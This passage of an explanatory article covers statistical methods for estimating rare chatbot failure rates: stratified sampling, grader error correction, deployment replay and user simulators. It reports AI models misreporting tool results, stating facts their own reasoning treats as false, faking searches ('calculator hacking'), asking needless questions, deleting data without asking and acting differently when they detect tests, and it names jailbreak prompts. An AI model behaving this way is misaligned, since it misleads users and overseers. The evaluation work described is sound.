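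Other methods adjust the allocation as they go or avoid a pilot. *TS-Neyman* (2026) updates its estimate of each stratum's variability as labels come in and uses it to choose which strata to label next. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has a smaller model answer every question ten times and sorts the questions into strata by how much the answers differ in meaning. It then uses the smaller model's consistency to predict how variable the larger model's results will be. The resulting estimate is unbiased even if the prediction is poor, provided that every stratum gets at least one test.

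On four benchmarks of questions with checkable answers, this method needed 22.9% fewer labels on average than plain random sampling for the same precision. Its settings limited the sampling rate in any stratum to at most 5/3 the rate in any other. The bank's chatbot fails a hundred times as often on hostile messages as on ordinary ones, so the bank needs much larger differences in sampling rates.

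### Sorting with a classifier that makes mistakes

In practice, the bank can't sort a million messages without error. It might use a classifier to flag messages that look hostile, but the classifier could easily miss a polite request for a former wife's address. Stratified sampling still works as long as the bank also samples the messages the classifier didn't flag.

Suppose that 10,000 of 1,000,000 conversations are hostile. The classifier flags 6,000 of these and wrongly flags 4,000 others. That leaves 990,000 unflagged conversations, of which 4,000 are hostile. People then read 1,000 random flagged conversations and 5,000 random unflagged ones, with these expected results:

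| Stratum | Conversations | Read | Hostile ones found | Sampling weight | Estimated hostile conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 1,000 | 600 | 10 | 6,000 |
| Unflagged | 990,000 | 5,000 | about 20 | 198 | about 4,000 |

The estimate includes the 4,000 hostile conversations that the classifier missed. An evaluator who reads only the 10,000 flagged conversations can learn that 60% of the flags are correct, but not how many hostile conversations the classifier missed.

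The estimated total of about 10,000 has a standard error of about 900. A plain random sample of 6,000 conversations would give a standard error of nearly 1,300, so using the flags saves about half the reading needed for the same precision. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 20 or so hostile conversations in the unflagged sample, because each represents 198 conversations. Reading more flagged conversations would barely reduce the standard error.

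A hostile conversation from the unflagged sample has to keep its weight of 198, because the weight depends on how the conversation entered the sample, not on what the reader found in it. Moving it to the flagged group because it turned out to be hostile would reduce its weight to 10. The 20 such conversations would then stand for only 200, and the estimate would again leave out most of the missing 4,000.

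The EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation, raises the same problem. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, built a filter that removed online comments containing any of ten keywords. It classified nearly 95% of about 1.7 million comments correctly, mainly because most comments were harmless, but it caught only about a third of the roughly 100,000 toxic ones. To measure that share, a platform has to sample comments that the filter let through.

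Wei and colleagues used a second classifier to sort those comments into strata by how toxic they seemed. Their best design saved up to half of the human labels that random sampling needed. They also applied the method to personal attacks in six Reddit communities and estimated that it would save 15% to 42% of the labels. Their classifier was trained on a different Reddit community, which probably made it less accurate. A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because people decide which comments count as attacks.

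### Giving every input its own chance

Some platforms use a score for each item instead of a few strata. Pinterest, an image-sharing site, estimates every day what share of views went to content that broke a given policy. An item's chance of selection depends on its number of views multiplied by its risk score plus a small constant, which ensures that items with very low scores can still be selected (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). Across three policy areas, these samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violating items as samples of the same size that ignored the risk score.

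Favouring high scores too strongly can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, using the risk score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Squaring the score narrowed it by roughly another 15%, but raising it to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. At the fourth power, violating items with low scores are rarely sampled, and when one is, its enormous weight makes the estimate jump. When Dobi and colleagues also simulated a risk score that had become much less accurate, the interval widened by 63%, but the average error stayed below 0.3% of the true rate.

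Liu and colleagues had the same difficulty. They adapted an existing method that sets each question's chance of selection by how uncertain a smaller model is about it, but the adapted versions did no better than plain random sampling. The smaller model was sometimes confident about questions that were hard for the larger model, and those questions got weights large enough to dominate the estimate. Strata are safer because all the questions in a stratum share one weight.

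An evaluator who gives each input its own chance of being selected can limit the weights by drawing part of the sample from the ordinary distribution of inputs. If at least 10% of the tests are drawn this way, no input can count for more than ten times what it would in a plain random sample of the same size. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) used this safeguard in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* to measure how often models fail on easy maths problems. With uniform sampling, measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million would take about 10 million tests. The researchers learned which numbers in a problem tended to cause mistakes and tested those more often. This reduced the number of tests needed by a factor of 156 in the best case, but by well under 20 in most cases. The method needs failures to cluster on a few kinds of input, and it helped little where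 they were more spread out.

Kish's effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, is a common diagnostic for uneven weights. The bank's Neyman design estimates the overall rate about as precisely as 17,600 tests with proportional allocation, but its Kish effective sample size is about 8,500, which makes it look worse than a plain random sample of 10,000. The formula treats results as equally variable in every stratum, so it leaves out the benefit of testing fewer of the predictable ordinary messages. It is still useful as a warning of extreme weights, and Dobi and colleagues monitor it alongside the number of violating items in the sample.

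### When the grader makes mistakes

Sampling weights magnify grading errors along with real failures. In the bank's example, the grader found 8 failures among 7,774 ordinary messages. If it had also wrongly marked one good reply in a thousand as a failure, it would have counted about 8 more by mistake. Each stands for 122 messages, so the estimate would rise by about 950 failures, or a third.

Dobi and colleagues give a formula for the effect on a rate. Let θ be the true failure rate, s the share of real failures that the grader catches and f the share of good replies that it wrongly marks as failures. The measured rate is then:

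measured rate = s × θ + f × (1 − θ)

If the true failure rate is 0.275%, and the grader catches 90% of failures but also marks 0.2% of good replies as failures, the measured rate is 0.447%. This is more than 60% too high, although the grader would look excellent on most tests of graders. When failures are rare, false alarms matter far more than missed failures because there are so many more good replies to get wrong.

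If the bank knows s and f, it can reverse the formula:

θ = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

To estimate s and f, people should regrade a random subset of the same weighted sample, since the grader may make more mistakes on some kinds of message than others. Regrading only clear-cut examples would make the grader look more accurate than it is. Errors in the estimates of s and f also make the corrected rate uncertain. If the bank estimated f from 1,000 good replies and found two false alarms, the 95% interval for f would run from about 0.02% to 0.7%, which is much too wide to correct a rate of 0.447%.

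It is usually better to have people check every failure the grader flags among the ordinary messages, about 24 replies in this example. This removes the false alarms with the most influence. It doesn't recover failures the grader missed, so people also need to read some of the replies the grader passed.

### Repeated messages from one person

Prolific users can make an evaluation set less informative than its size suggests. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) report that in the public chat log WildChat, 211 users sent one jailbreak prompt, nicknamed Narotica, 3,903 times, an average of about 18 times each. Another 2,337 messages contained the prompt Do Anything Now, sent by 531 users.

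One person's messages tend to succeed or fail together, so a second message from the same person usually adds less information than a message from somebody new. The design effect measures this loss. If the sample contains m messages from each person, it is:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the results are for one person's messages, and is not the ρ in Meng's identity. It is 0 if those results are no more alike than results for different people's messages, and 1 if they are identical. Dividing the number of messages by the design effect gives the number of independent messages that would be equally informative. For the 3,903 Narotica messages, a ρ of 0.5 gives a design effect of about 9.7, which leaves the equivalent of about 400 independent messages. A ρ of 1 would leave the equivalent of 211, one per user. The formula assumes that everyone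 sends the same number of messages, and the loss is larger when a few people send most of them.

The correlation can be substantial in ordinary benchmarks too. DROP, a reading test, asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages. When Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, accounted for this grouping in results from Anthropic models, the standard error for DROP roughly tripled. Squaring this increase gives a design effect of about 9, which implies a ρ of roughly 0.5. On another reading test, RACE-H, the standard error rose by only 10%, so evaluators should estimate the effect from their data instead of assuming a value.

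Whether grouping by sender matters also depends on the claim. Repeated senders cause no trouble if the bank draws single messages at random from last quarter's traffic and only wants that quarter's failure rate, because each message is drawn independently of who sent it. Grouping matters when the bank takes several messages from each person it selects. It also matters when the bank wants to predict next quarter's failures, because a customer who sent hundreds of awkward messages may have left by then and others may have arrived.

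The bank can limit the loss by sampling users first and then taking only a few messages from each. It must still weight the results by how much each person wrote. Suppose it selects 1 customer in 50 at random and takes at most three messages from each. If a customer sent only one message, that message has a weight of 50. If a customer sent 60, each of the three sampled messages has a weight of 50 × 20, or 1,000. Weights this uneven make the estimate less precise. Montaquila and Kalton describe how to avoid this by selecting each group with a probability proportional to its size and then taking the same number of items from each. If the bank selects customers in proportion to how many messages they sent and takes one from each, all messages have the same weight.

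All 211 Narotica users sent essentially the same prompt, so a chatbot that resists it from one user will probably resist it from the others. Sampling by user is therefore not enough for copied attacks. To draw conclusions about attacks in general, an evaluator should treat all copies of a prompt as one group.

Duplicates belong in the sample when the claim is about how often something happens. Facebook (2019) samples views, not posts, to measure how much rule-breaking content people see, so a post with a million views is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post with one. Similarly, if the Narotica prompt works 3,903 times, it counts as 3,903 failures. When the claim is about how many different attacks a chatbot resists, each prompt should count once. Storing each prompt once with a count, as suggested earlier for greetings, supports both kinds of claim.

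### When a test finds no failures

Suppose the chatbot handles all 777 hostile messages correctly. Its failure rate on hostile messages could still be above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately:

95% upper limit = 3 / n

This is the rule of three. For 777 messages the limit is about 0.39%, and for 100 messages it is about 3%. To show that a failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, the bank would need about 300,000 tests with no failures.

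Drug regulators use the rule for side effects that no patient in a trial experienced. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups, such as patients of one sex or age group, with n as the size of the subgroup. It adds that the rule can overstate the real frequency of a side effect that nobody in the trial had. The rule gives an upper limit, and reporting that limit as an estimate would make small tests look alarming.

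The rule needs adjusting for weighted samples. If the bank's Neyman design found no failures in any stratum, the upper limit for the overall rate would be 3 times the largest sampling weight, divided by the number of messages in the traffic. That gives 3 × 122.2 / 1,000,000, or about 0.037%, slightly above the 0.03% from a plain random sample of 10,000. With equal allocation, the limit would be about 0.086%, because each ordinary message would have a weight of 285. If grouping produced a design effect of 5 among the 777 hostile messages, they would count as about 155 independent ones, and the limit for the hostile group would rise from 0.39% to 1.9%.

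Torabi, Arora and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks*, studied Facebook policies with violation rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 items. The company could label about 1,000 items a day for each policy, and on many days none of them broke the rule. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by redrawing the sample from itself many times, fails on such days because every redrawn sample also contains no violations. The estimated rate is then exactly zero, with no uncertainty.

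Torabi and colleagues instead sort items into bands by classifier score, add a small imaginary number of violating and harmless items to each band, then combine the bands and report an upper limit. *Prevalence*, Meta's public description of its current method, likewise says that the company publishes only upper limits for the rarest violations, and that small changes in these limits may not reflect any real change.

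### Inputs with no chance of selection

All these corrections require every input in the target population to have some chance of being sampled. An input's sampling weight is 1 divided by that chance, so the weight is undefined if the chance is zero. Meta states that its measurement covers places that account for more than 90% of views on Facebook and Instagram, but not private conversations, so its figures don't include violations there.

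Suppose that 1% of the bank's messages come through a price-comparison website and never enter the bank's log. The failure rate on logged messages is 0.275%. The overall rate could then be anywhere from 0.272%, if the chatbot never fails on the missing messages, to 1.272%, if it fails on all of them. Testing on more logged messages cannot narrow that range.

Montaquila and Kalton describe how survey statisticians adjust for people missing from their lists. They take totals from another source, such as a census, and raise the weights of similar people who are on the list. The bank could do the same if its log contained too few messages from mobile phones and it knew how many had been sent. The adjustment assumes that the missing phone messages fail about as often as the logged ones, which is plausible if a technical fault lost them at random. The same assumption is much less plausible for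 messages from banned accounts, because the remaining customers are a poor guide to what banned ones send.

Using a second source of messages is better than relying on an assumption. Survey statisticians call this dual-frame sampling, where a second list covers people the first one misses. If the price-comparison website keeps its own log, the bank could test 300 random messages from it. With 30 failures, the failure rate for that group would be about 10%, with a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 13%. Combining this interval with the rate for logged messages gives an overall rate between about 0.34% and 0.41%, before allowing for sampling error in the bank's own log.

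## Replaying deployment conversations to predict failure rates

A weighted sample of last quarter's messages shows the bank how often its current chatbot fails. If the bank plans to replace the chatbot, it needs the failure rate of a version that no customer has used yet. It could send the new version the messages that customers sent the old one and grade the replies. Nobody wrote these messages for a test, so they include careless and bizarre inputs at roughly the rate people send them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes OpenAI's test of this method on ChatGPT, which it calls deployment simulation.

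### From a past conversation to a forecast

1. Draw user messages at random from recent deployment traffic, giving each message the same chance.
2. Keep the conversation up to and including the chosen message, delete everything after it, and have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of failure that nobody was tracking.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the instructions for every grader, and use the share of replies that fail as the forecast.
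5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real replies and publish how far off the forecasts were.

Suppose a customer wrote "card didnt work agian fix it", the bank's old chatbot asked which card, and the customer answered "the blue one". If the bank samples the customer's second message, the new chatbot sees both customer messages and the old chatbot's question, then writes its own reply.

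Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in "Thinking" versions that reason before they answer. They tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven involved harmful content, such as harassment, and nine involved misaligned behaviour, such as misreporting what a tool had done. Another OpenAI model graded the replies.

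Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. The researchers registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release, then improved the replay software and registered new forecasts on 20 April. GPT-5.4 was in use by then, but they had not yet looked at its failure rates. They made the forecasts for the earlier models retrospectively.

### Will a failure become more or less common?

Williams and colleagues compared replay with a set of difficult prompts that OpenAI already used when deciding on launches. These prompts came from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved, and they covered nine kinds of harmful content. Across three releases, the real failure rate for one of these kinds rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the difficult prompts did so for seven (54%).

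Three of the six misses by the difficult prompts concerned extremist content. Every model passed all of the difficult prompts on that topic, so the models tied, and the researchers counted ties as misses. With extremism excluded, replay was right nine times out of ten and the difficult prompts were right seven times out of ten.

Across all 27 changes, large and small, replay predicted the direction correctly 20 times and the difficult prompts did so 16 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers can't know before a release which rates will change a lot, but they can see when replay forecasts a large change. The published rates include 12 forecasts of a change of at least 1.5×, and ten of those had the right direction.

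The difficult prompts sometimes gave misleading results because they over-represent what earlier models found hard. GPT-5.1 failed on 4.1% of the difficult prompts about violent crime, up from 1.8% for GPT-5, while the rate in real traffic fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies. Rates from the two kinds of test also differ greatly in size. GPT-5.4 failed on 16.9% of the difficult prompts about graphic violence but on about 0.014% of real traffic.

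### How close the forecast rates were

The table shows eight of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies.

| Failure | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating facts that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misreporting or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
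| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Asking needless questions instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The researchers measure error as a factor, dividing the larger of the forecast and real rates by the smaller. OpenAI's announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of 1.5×. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The researchers forecast a fall in the rate, but it tripled, and their forecast was 21 times too low.

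For GPT-5.4, replaying conversations predicted failure rates about as accurately as assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue. Both methods have a median error of about 1.5×, calculated from the published rates. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates across three releases, on a logarithmic scale, but much of that correlation arises because some failures are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation with the real rates is about 0.88 for the forecasts and about 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates.

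The researchers predicted that replay would beat the assumption of no change, but their formal test did not support this (p = 0.66). The test scores each forecast by how unlikely the number of failures later found would be if the forecast were right. Replay scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. Its loss on untrue facts cancelled its large gain on misreported tool results, and calculator hacking added a further loss. Even without calculator hacking, replay would not have scored better on average.

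Replay came closer than a forecast of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5×, and in three of the nine that changed less. This comparison favors replay, since a forecast of no change must be badly wrong wherever the rate changed a lot. Still, assuming no change can never alert developers to a coming change, and replay correctly predicted that misreported tool results would triple.

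Replay predicted failure rates better than estimates from the difficult prompts did in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). The researchers do not treat this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the difficult-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes. Before the correction, replay had done better in eight of the nine.

### Separating replay errors from changed inputs

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the real product, for instance in how its tools respond. It can also be wrong because people send the new model different messages. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by also replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release. The calculation is:

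forecast / real rate = (replay on old traffic / replay on new traffic) × (replay on new traffic / real rate)

The fraction in the left-hand brackets measures the effect of changed inputs, because the model and replay software stay the same. The fraction in the right-hand brackets measures the effect of the replay environment, because the conversations stay the same.

Suppose the bank's new chatbot fails on 0.20% of real messages. Replaying the old traffic had given a forecast of 0.15%, and replaying the new traffic gives 0.10%. The replay environment halved the failure rate and the older inputs raised it by half, so the forecast was only a quarter too low. When errors partly cancel like this, the method may look more accurate than it is.

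For GPT-5.4, the replay environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5× instead of 21×. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they ran the model with different software from the live product's, which they say they have since fixed. This is more encouraging than a change in users would have been, because engineers can fix software.

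The inputs do change, though. Failure rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Changes to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this. Williams and colleagues used traffic from a long period but now think using only the most recent might have worked better. The bank could calculate a separate forecast from each of the last few weeks' traffic to see how much the choice of period matters.

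#### Comparing one replay with another

Before release, a developer can check the replay environment by replaying the current model on its own traffic and comparing the failure rate with the known real rate. Suppose the bank's current chatbot fails on 0.275% of real messages but 0.22% in replay, and the new one fails on 0.11% in replay. The new chatbot's replayed rate is half the current one's, so the bank might forecast half of 0.275%, or about 0.14%, instead of 0.11%. This assumes that replay distorts both chatbots' rates by the same factor.

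In OpenAI's harassment figures, the replayed rate was 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, so replay predicted almost no change. Comparing GPT-5.4's replayed rate with GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 would instead suggest a sharp fall. Multiplying that real rate by the ratio of the two replayed rates gives a forecast of about 54 for GPT-5.4, much closer to the eventual 63.4 than the replayed rate alone.

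For the nine kinds of harmful content with both replayed rates available, the correction brings four forecasts closer to GPT-5.4's real rate, moves four further away and leaves one unchanged.

### People missing from both the forecast and the check

Williams and colleagues left out users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They also left out:

- Temporary Chats, which ChatGPT keeps out of a user's history
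- OpenAI employees
- ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations
- the API, through which other companies' software uses the models
- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent
- every conversation with an attached file

Some of these exclusions protect privacy, and the last was a technical limitation. But the exclusions probably remove some of the same inputs that cooperative testers don't supply. Someone planning a fraud has a reason to use a Temporary Chat or refuse data use, and someone running an attack by script may well use the API. An attached file can contain a hidden instruction or be the wrong file.

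The check after release used the same exclusions, so a close match between forecast and outcome shows only that replay works for the users it includes. Suppose a fifth of the bank's messages come from customers who refused to let their data be used. The bank forecasts a failure rate of 0.20% from the remaining messages, and after release it finds the same rate among customers who allowed it. If the new chatbot fails on 1% of the excluded messages, the overall failure rate is 0.36%, but the check would not detect the difference.

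The bank should at least state what share of its traffic it excluded. It may also be able to compare the excluded traffic with the rest without reading anyone's messages, for example by counting complaints or requests for a human. A large difference would suggest that the forecast doesn't apply to the excluded traffic.

Grading errors can stay hidden in the same way. The same graders score the replays and the real replies, so a grader that misses half of all harassment will miss about half in both. The forecast will then look accurate even though the real rate is twice as high.

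### One reply, and only common failures

A replay ends after one new reply, so the user cannot react to the new model. If a bank's new chatbot gives a curt answer, the replay won't show the customer losing patience and swearing at it. It also won't show customers discovering that the new chatbot can move money between accounts and starting to ask for transfers.

The old model also shaped the earlier turns of each replayed conversation. A customer may have pasted in a full card number because the old chatbot asked a confusing question. In the replay, the new chatbot has to deal with that number, even if it would have asked a clearer question and the customer would never have sent it.

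Williams and colleagues tried replaying several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in the forecasts, though they give no figures. That result may not hold for a model that changes what people use the product for. They tested only one series of similar models, and they say these tests don't show how well the method would work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

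Random replay also misses rare failures. OpenAI does not expect its version to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure with exactly that frequency has a 37% chance of never appearing in 200,000 replays. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling as a remedy but did not test it.

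Calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, is the only new kind of failure that the automated audit has been shown to detect. The researchers established only afterwards that the audit would have found it before that release, and the behaviour was fairly common, so this is weak evidence that the audit would catch subtler failures. They found no new kind of misaligned behaviour in about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations. They conclude that no new kind occurs in more than about 3 in 100,000 conversations, but this depends on the assumption that the audit notices anything that appears at least ten times.

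### Replaying a public log instead

Outside researchers cannot normally replay ChatGPT conversations, because OpenAI keeps them private. Williams and colleagues tested whether the public log WildChat could be used instead, despite its age and unusual users. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each regenerate the last reply in 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the failure rates with those in real ChatGPT traffic.

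The average error using WildChat was 2.44×, compared with 1.75× using recent private conversations. The researchers also used WildChat to predict which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure, and were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outsider could use such estimates to tell a common failure from a very rare one, but would struggle to confirm that a rate had fallen by a third.

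A companion OpenAI blog post, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), reports larger errors than the paper. It found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. When the model's written reasoning was hidden from the grader, since outsiders usually cannot see it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 3.6× to 4.0×, compared with 2.5× to 3.1× in the paper. Sheahan and Carroll explain that their analysis covers additional models, five in all, including GPT-5 and the older o3. Their list of 19 failure categories also differs slightly from the paper's 20.

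The forecasts were much worse for six agent-related categories, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task. WildChat consists mostly of short conversations without tools, and about two thirds of those sampled had at most two user messages. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors in these six categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. That figure must use a different measure from the 3.6× average, which covers eight categories, including all six of these. An error factor can't be less than 1, so if the six had averaged 37× or more, the overall average would have been at least 28×. It is plausible that WildChat predicts agent failures badly, but the figure of 37 is hard to interpret.

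A public log also lets anyone compare different companies' models on the same inputs. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four developers and used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs of these models in the same order.

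The researchers are unsure whether this means that ordinary conversations reveal something about dangerous behaviour or that both scores mostly reflect general quality. They could not compare the results with real failure rates for the other companies' models, because those companies' traffic is private too. The judge may also have favoured OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge barely changed the order, but o3 is another OpenAI model.

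### Whether models recognise a replay as a test

A model that detects a test may behave better than it does in use. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as real traffic or tests. It labelled 5.1% of replayed ChatGPT conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests. For ordinary evaluations, the figure was 98.9% to 100%, largely because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions.

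Replays of agents are harder to make realistic, because an agent's next step depends on files and websites that may have changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another model simulate the tools' responses. In a test on its employees' coding tasks, a judge compared a real and a replayed version and had to pick the real one. The judge mistook the replay for the real version 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had little information. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulating model had the original conversation, a copy of the code and examples of past tool responses.

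### Later forecasts

OpenAI has since used replay in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares replays of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 on the same ChatGPT traffic, leaving out conversations with images or other media. It forecasts that Sol will produce about as much disallowed content overall as GPT-5.5, but that sexual content will rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. When OpenAI checked the replay environment by replaying GPT-5.5 on that model's own traffic, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour.

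The card marks a change as significant if chance would produce one at least as large less than 10% of the time, and it doesn't adjust for the number of categories. With 20 categories, about two could pass that test by chance, so small forecast changes deserve some suspicion.

OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the replay software. A bank that wants to learn from its forecasts should keep working copies of the software, the graders and the sampled conversations until it has compared the forecasts with real use.

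The GPT-5.6 card also covers coding tasks inside OpenAI. Replay suggested that seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, would be more common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5. When OpenAI monitored real use by its staff, it saw increases of similar size.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports replays of 54,218 internal coding tasks. The monitor flagged 34 of GPT-6 Astra's replays as serious, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models. These replays may have been easier to recognise as tests than the ChatGPT ones. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol after excluding tasks where either model voiced this awareness, although a model can suspect a test without writing it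 down. All the tasks came from OpenAI staff, so the company treats the result as evidence about risk inside OpenAI, not as a direct measure of how the model behaves for customers.

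## Simulating impatient, vague and uncooperative users

A bank that has not launched its chatbot has no conversations to replay. Even with recordings, replay can test only one new reply, because the recorded user can't respond to it. Evaluators often use a user simulator instead, which is a language model instructed to play the user. A simulator can hold a long conversation with any chatbot and costs much less than a paid person, but most simulators are even more cooperative than the recruited testers they replace.

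### How a simulated conversation works

1. The tester writes a goal and the facts the user knows, such as "a shop declined your blue debit card yesterday and you want it to work again". The chatbot never sees this text.
2. The tester adds instructions about behaviour, for example to give out facts gradually and invent nothing.
3. The simulator writes an opening message, the chatbot replies, and they take turns.
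4. The conversation ends when the simulator signals that it has finished or when it reaches a set limit. A grader then checks whether the chatbot met the goal.

Many researchers use τ-bench, a benchmark in which simulated customers ask an airline's or a shop's AI agent to change bookings or accept returns. Software scores the agent by comparing the company's final database with the correct one. The simulator ends the conversation only when the customer's goal is met. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) points out that such a customer can never decide to give up.

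### People in place of simulators

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks. Three separate groups each covered every task, which gave 495 conversations. The researchers then ran the same tasks with 31 simulators. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and 77.8% of the time with the most favourable simulator, so it failed about 1.6 times as often with people.

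The 77.8% is the highest of many results, so luck probably contributed to it. But most general-purpose models gave a higher success rate than people did, while four models trained specially to imitate people gave lower ones. Zhou and colleagues think those four mostly failed to follow their complicated instructions, so a low success rate doesn't show that a simulator is realistic.

The simulators also wrote differently from people. The table compares people with one of the simulators, GPT-4o.

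| Share of the user's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain a polite word such as "please" or "sorry" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| switch to another approach or request | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person playing the customer typed only those. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, put them in a full sentence and added that it unfortunately didn't remember the order number. GPT-4o finished in three turns, while the person took eight.

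#### The index, and what it can hide

Zhou and colleagues' index is the average of six scores, each out of 100. Four cover the user's behaviour: style, how much information they give and how early, how they handle uncertainty, and how they react when things go wrong. The fifth compares the agent's success rates with simulators and with people, and the sixth compares the ratings that simulators and people gave the agent afterwards.

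For a behavioural measure with the value M for the simulator and H for people, the score is:

score = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

A simulator scores 100 on a measure when its value equals the value for people. Of GPT-4o's messages, 1.0% were short, compared with 29.0% of people's, which would score about 7. Its politeness would score about 48. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an index of 76.0. When the researchers compared the groups of people with one another, the index was 92.7.

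A simulator with a higher index doesn't necessarily give a more accurate success rate. The researchers sorted the tasks by difficulty and measured the average gap between the agent's success with each simulator and with people. The gap was 9.6 percentage points for GPT-4o, whose index was only 71.2, and 11.9 points for DeepSeek-V3.1. The groups of people differed from one another by 8.1 points. These gaps are too uncertain to rank the two simulators, but GPT-4o came fairly close to the human success rates even though its style scored only 31.5 out of 100. An evaluator who wants a failure rate should therefore start with the outcome gap, while someone studying how an agent handles frustration needs the behavioural scores.

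The success rates are also rough. Participants thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the software marked as failures. Some participants may have been wrong, since a customer can't see what the agent wrote in the database, but later audits of τ-bench also found faulty tasks and scoring. Because the software scored conversations with people and simulators the same way, the comparison between them is more trustworthy than either rate.

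### Role-players and customers who can leave

The 451 people were paid US crowdworkers, and none had a real flight to change. GPT-5 screened their conversations for convincing role-play and reasonable effort, and the researchers kept only those that passed. In a check on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 15, including six that a researcher considered good enough. Like other quality filters for crowdworkers, this one probably removed careless users. The study therefore shows that simulators are easier to deal with than paid role-players, but not how either compares with real customers. Recruited callers to the Let's Go bus line completed more calls than the public did, so the gap between simulators and customers may well exceed 14 points.

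Chen compared simulated customers with real ones, parents who talked to an AI sales agent at a Chinese matchmaking service. In 793 of the 2,790 conversations, the parent went on to pay. At several points in a sample of the conversations, a simulator read the conversation so far and wrote the parent's next message. A second model then judged how close the parent seemed to buying in the real message and in the simulated one.

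Among parents who never paid, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. Where one real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated parent's message was about the price. After a sales pitch, 45% of real replies suggested that the parent was considering the purchase, compared with 75% of simulated replies. A pushy sales agent would therefore look better in simulation than it is with real parents.

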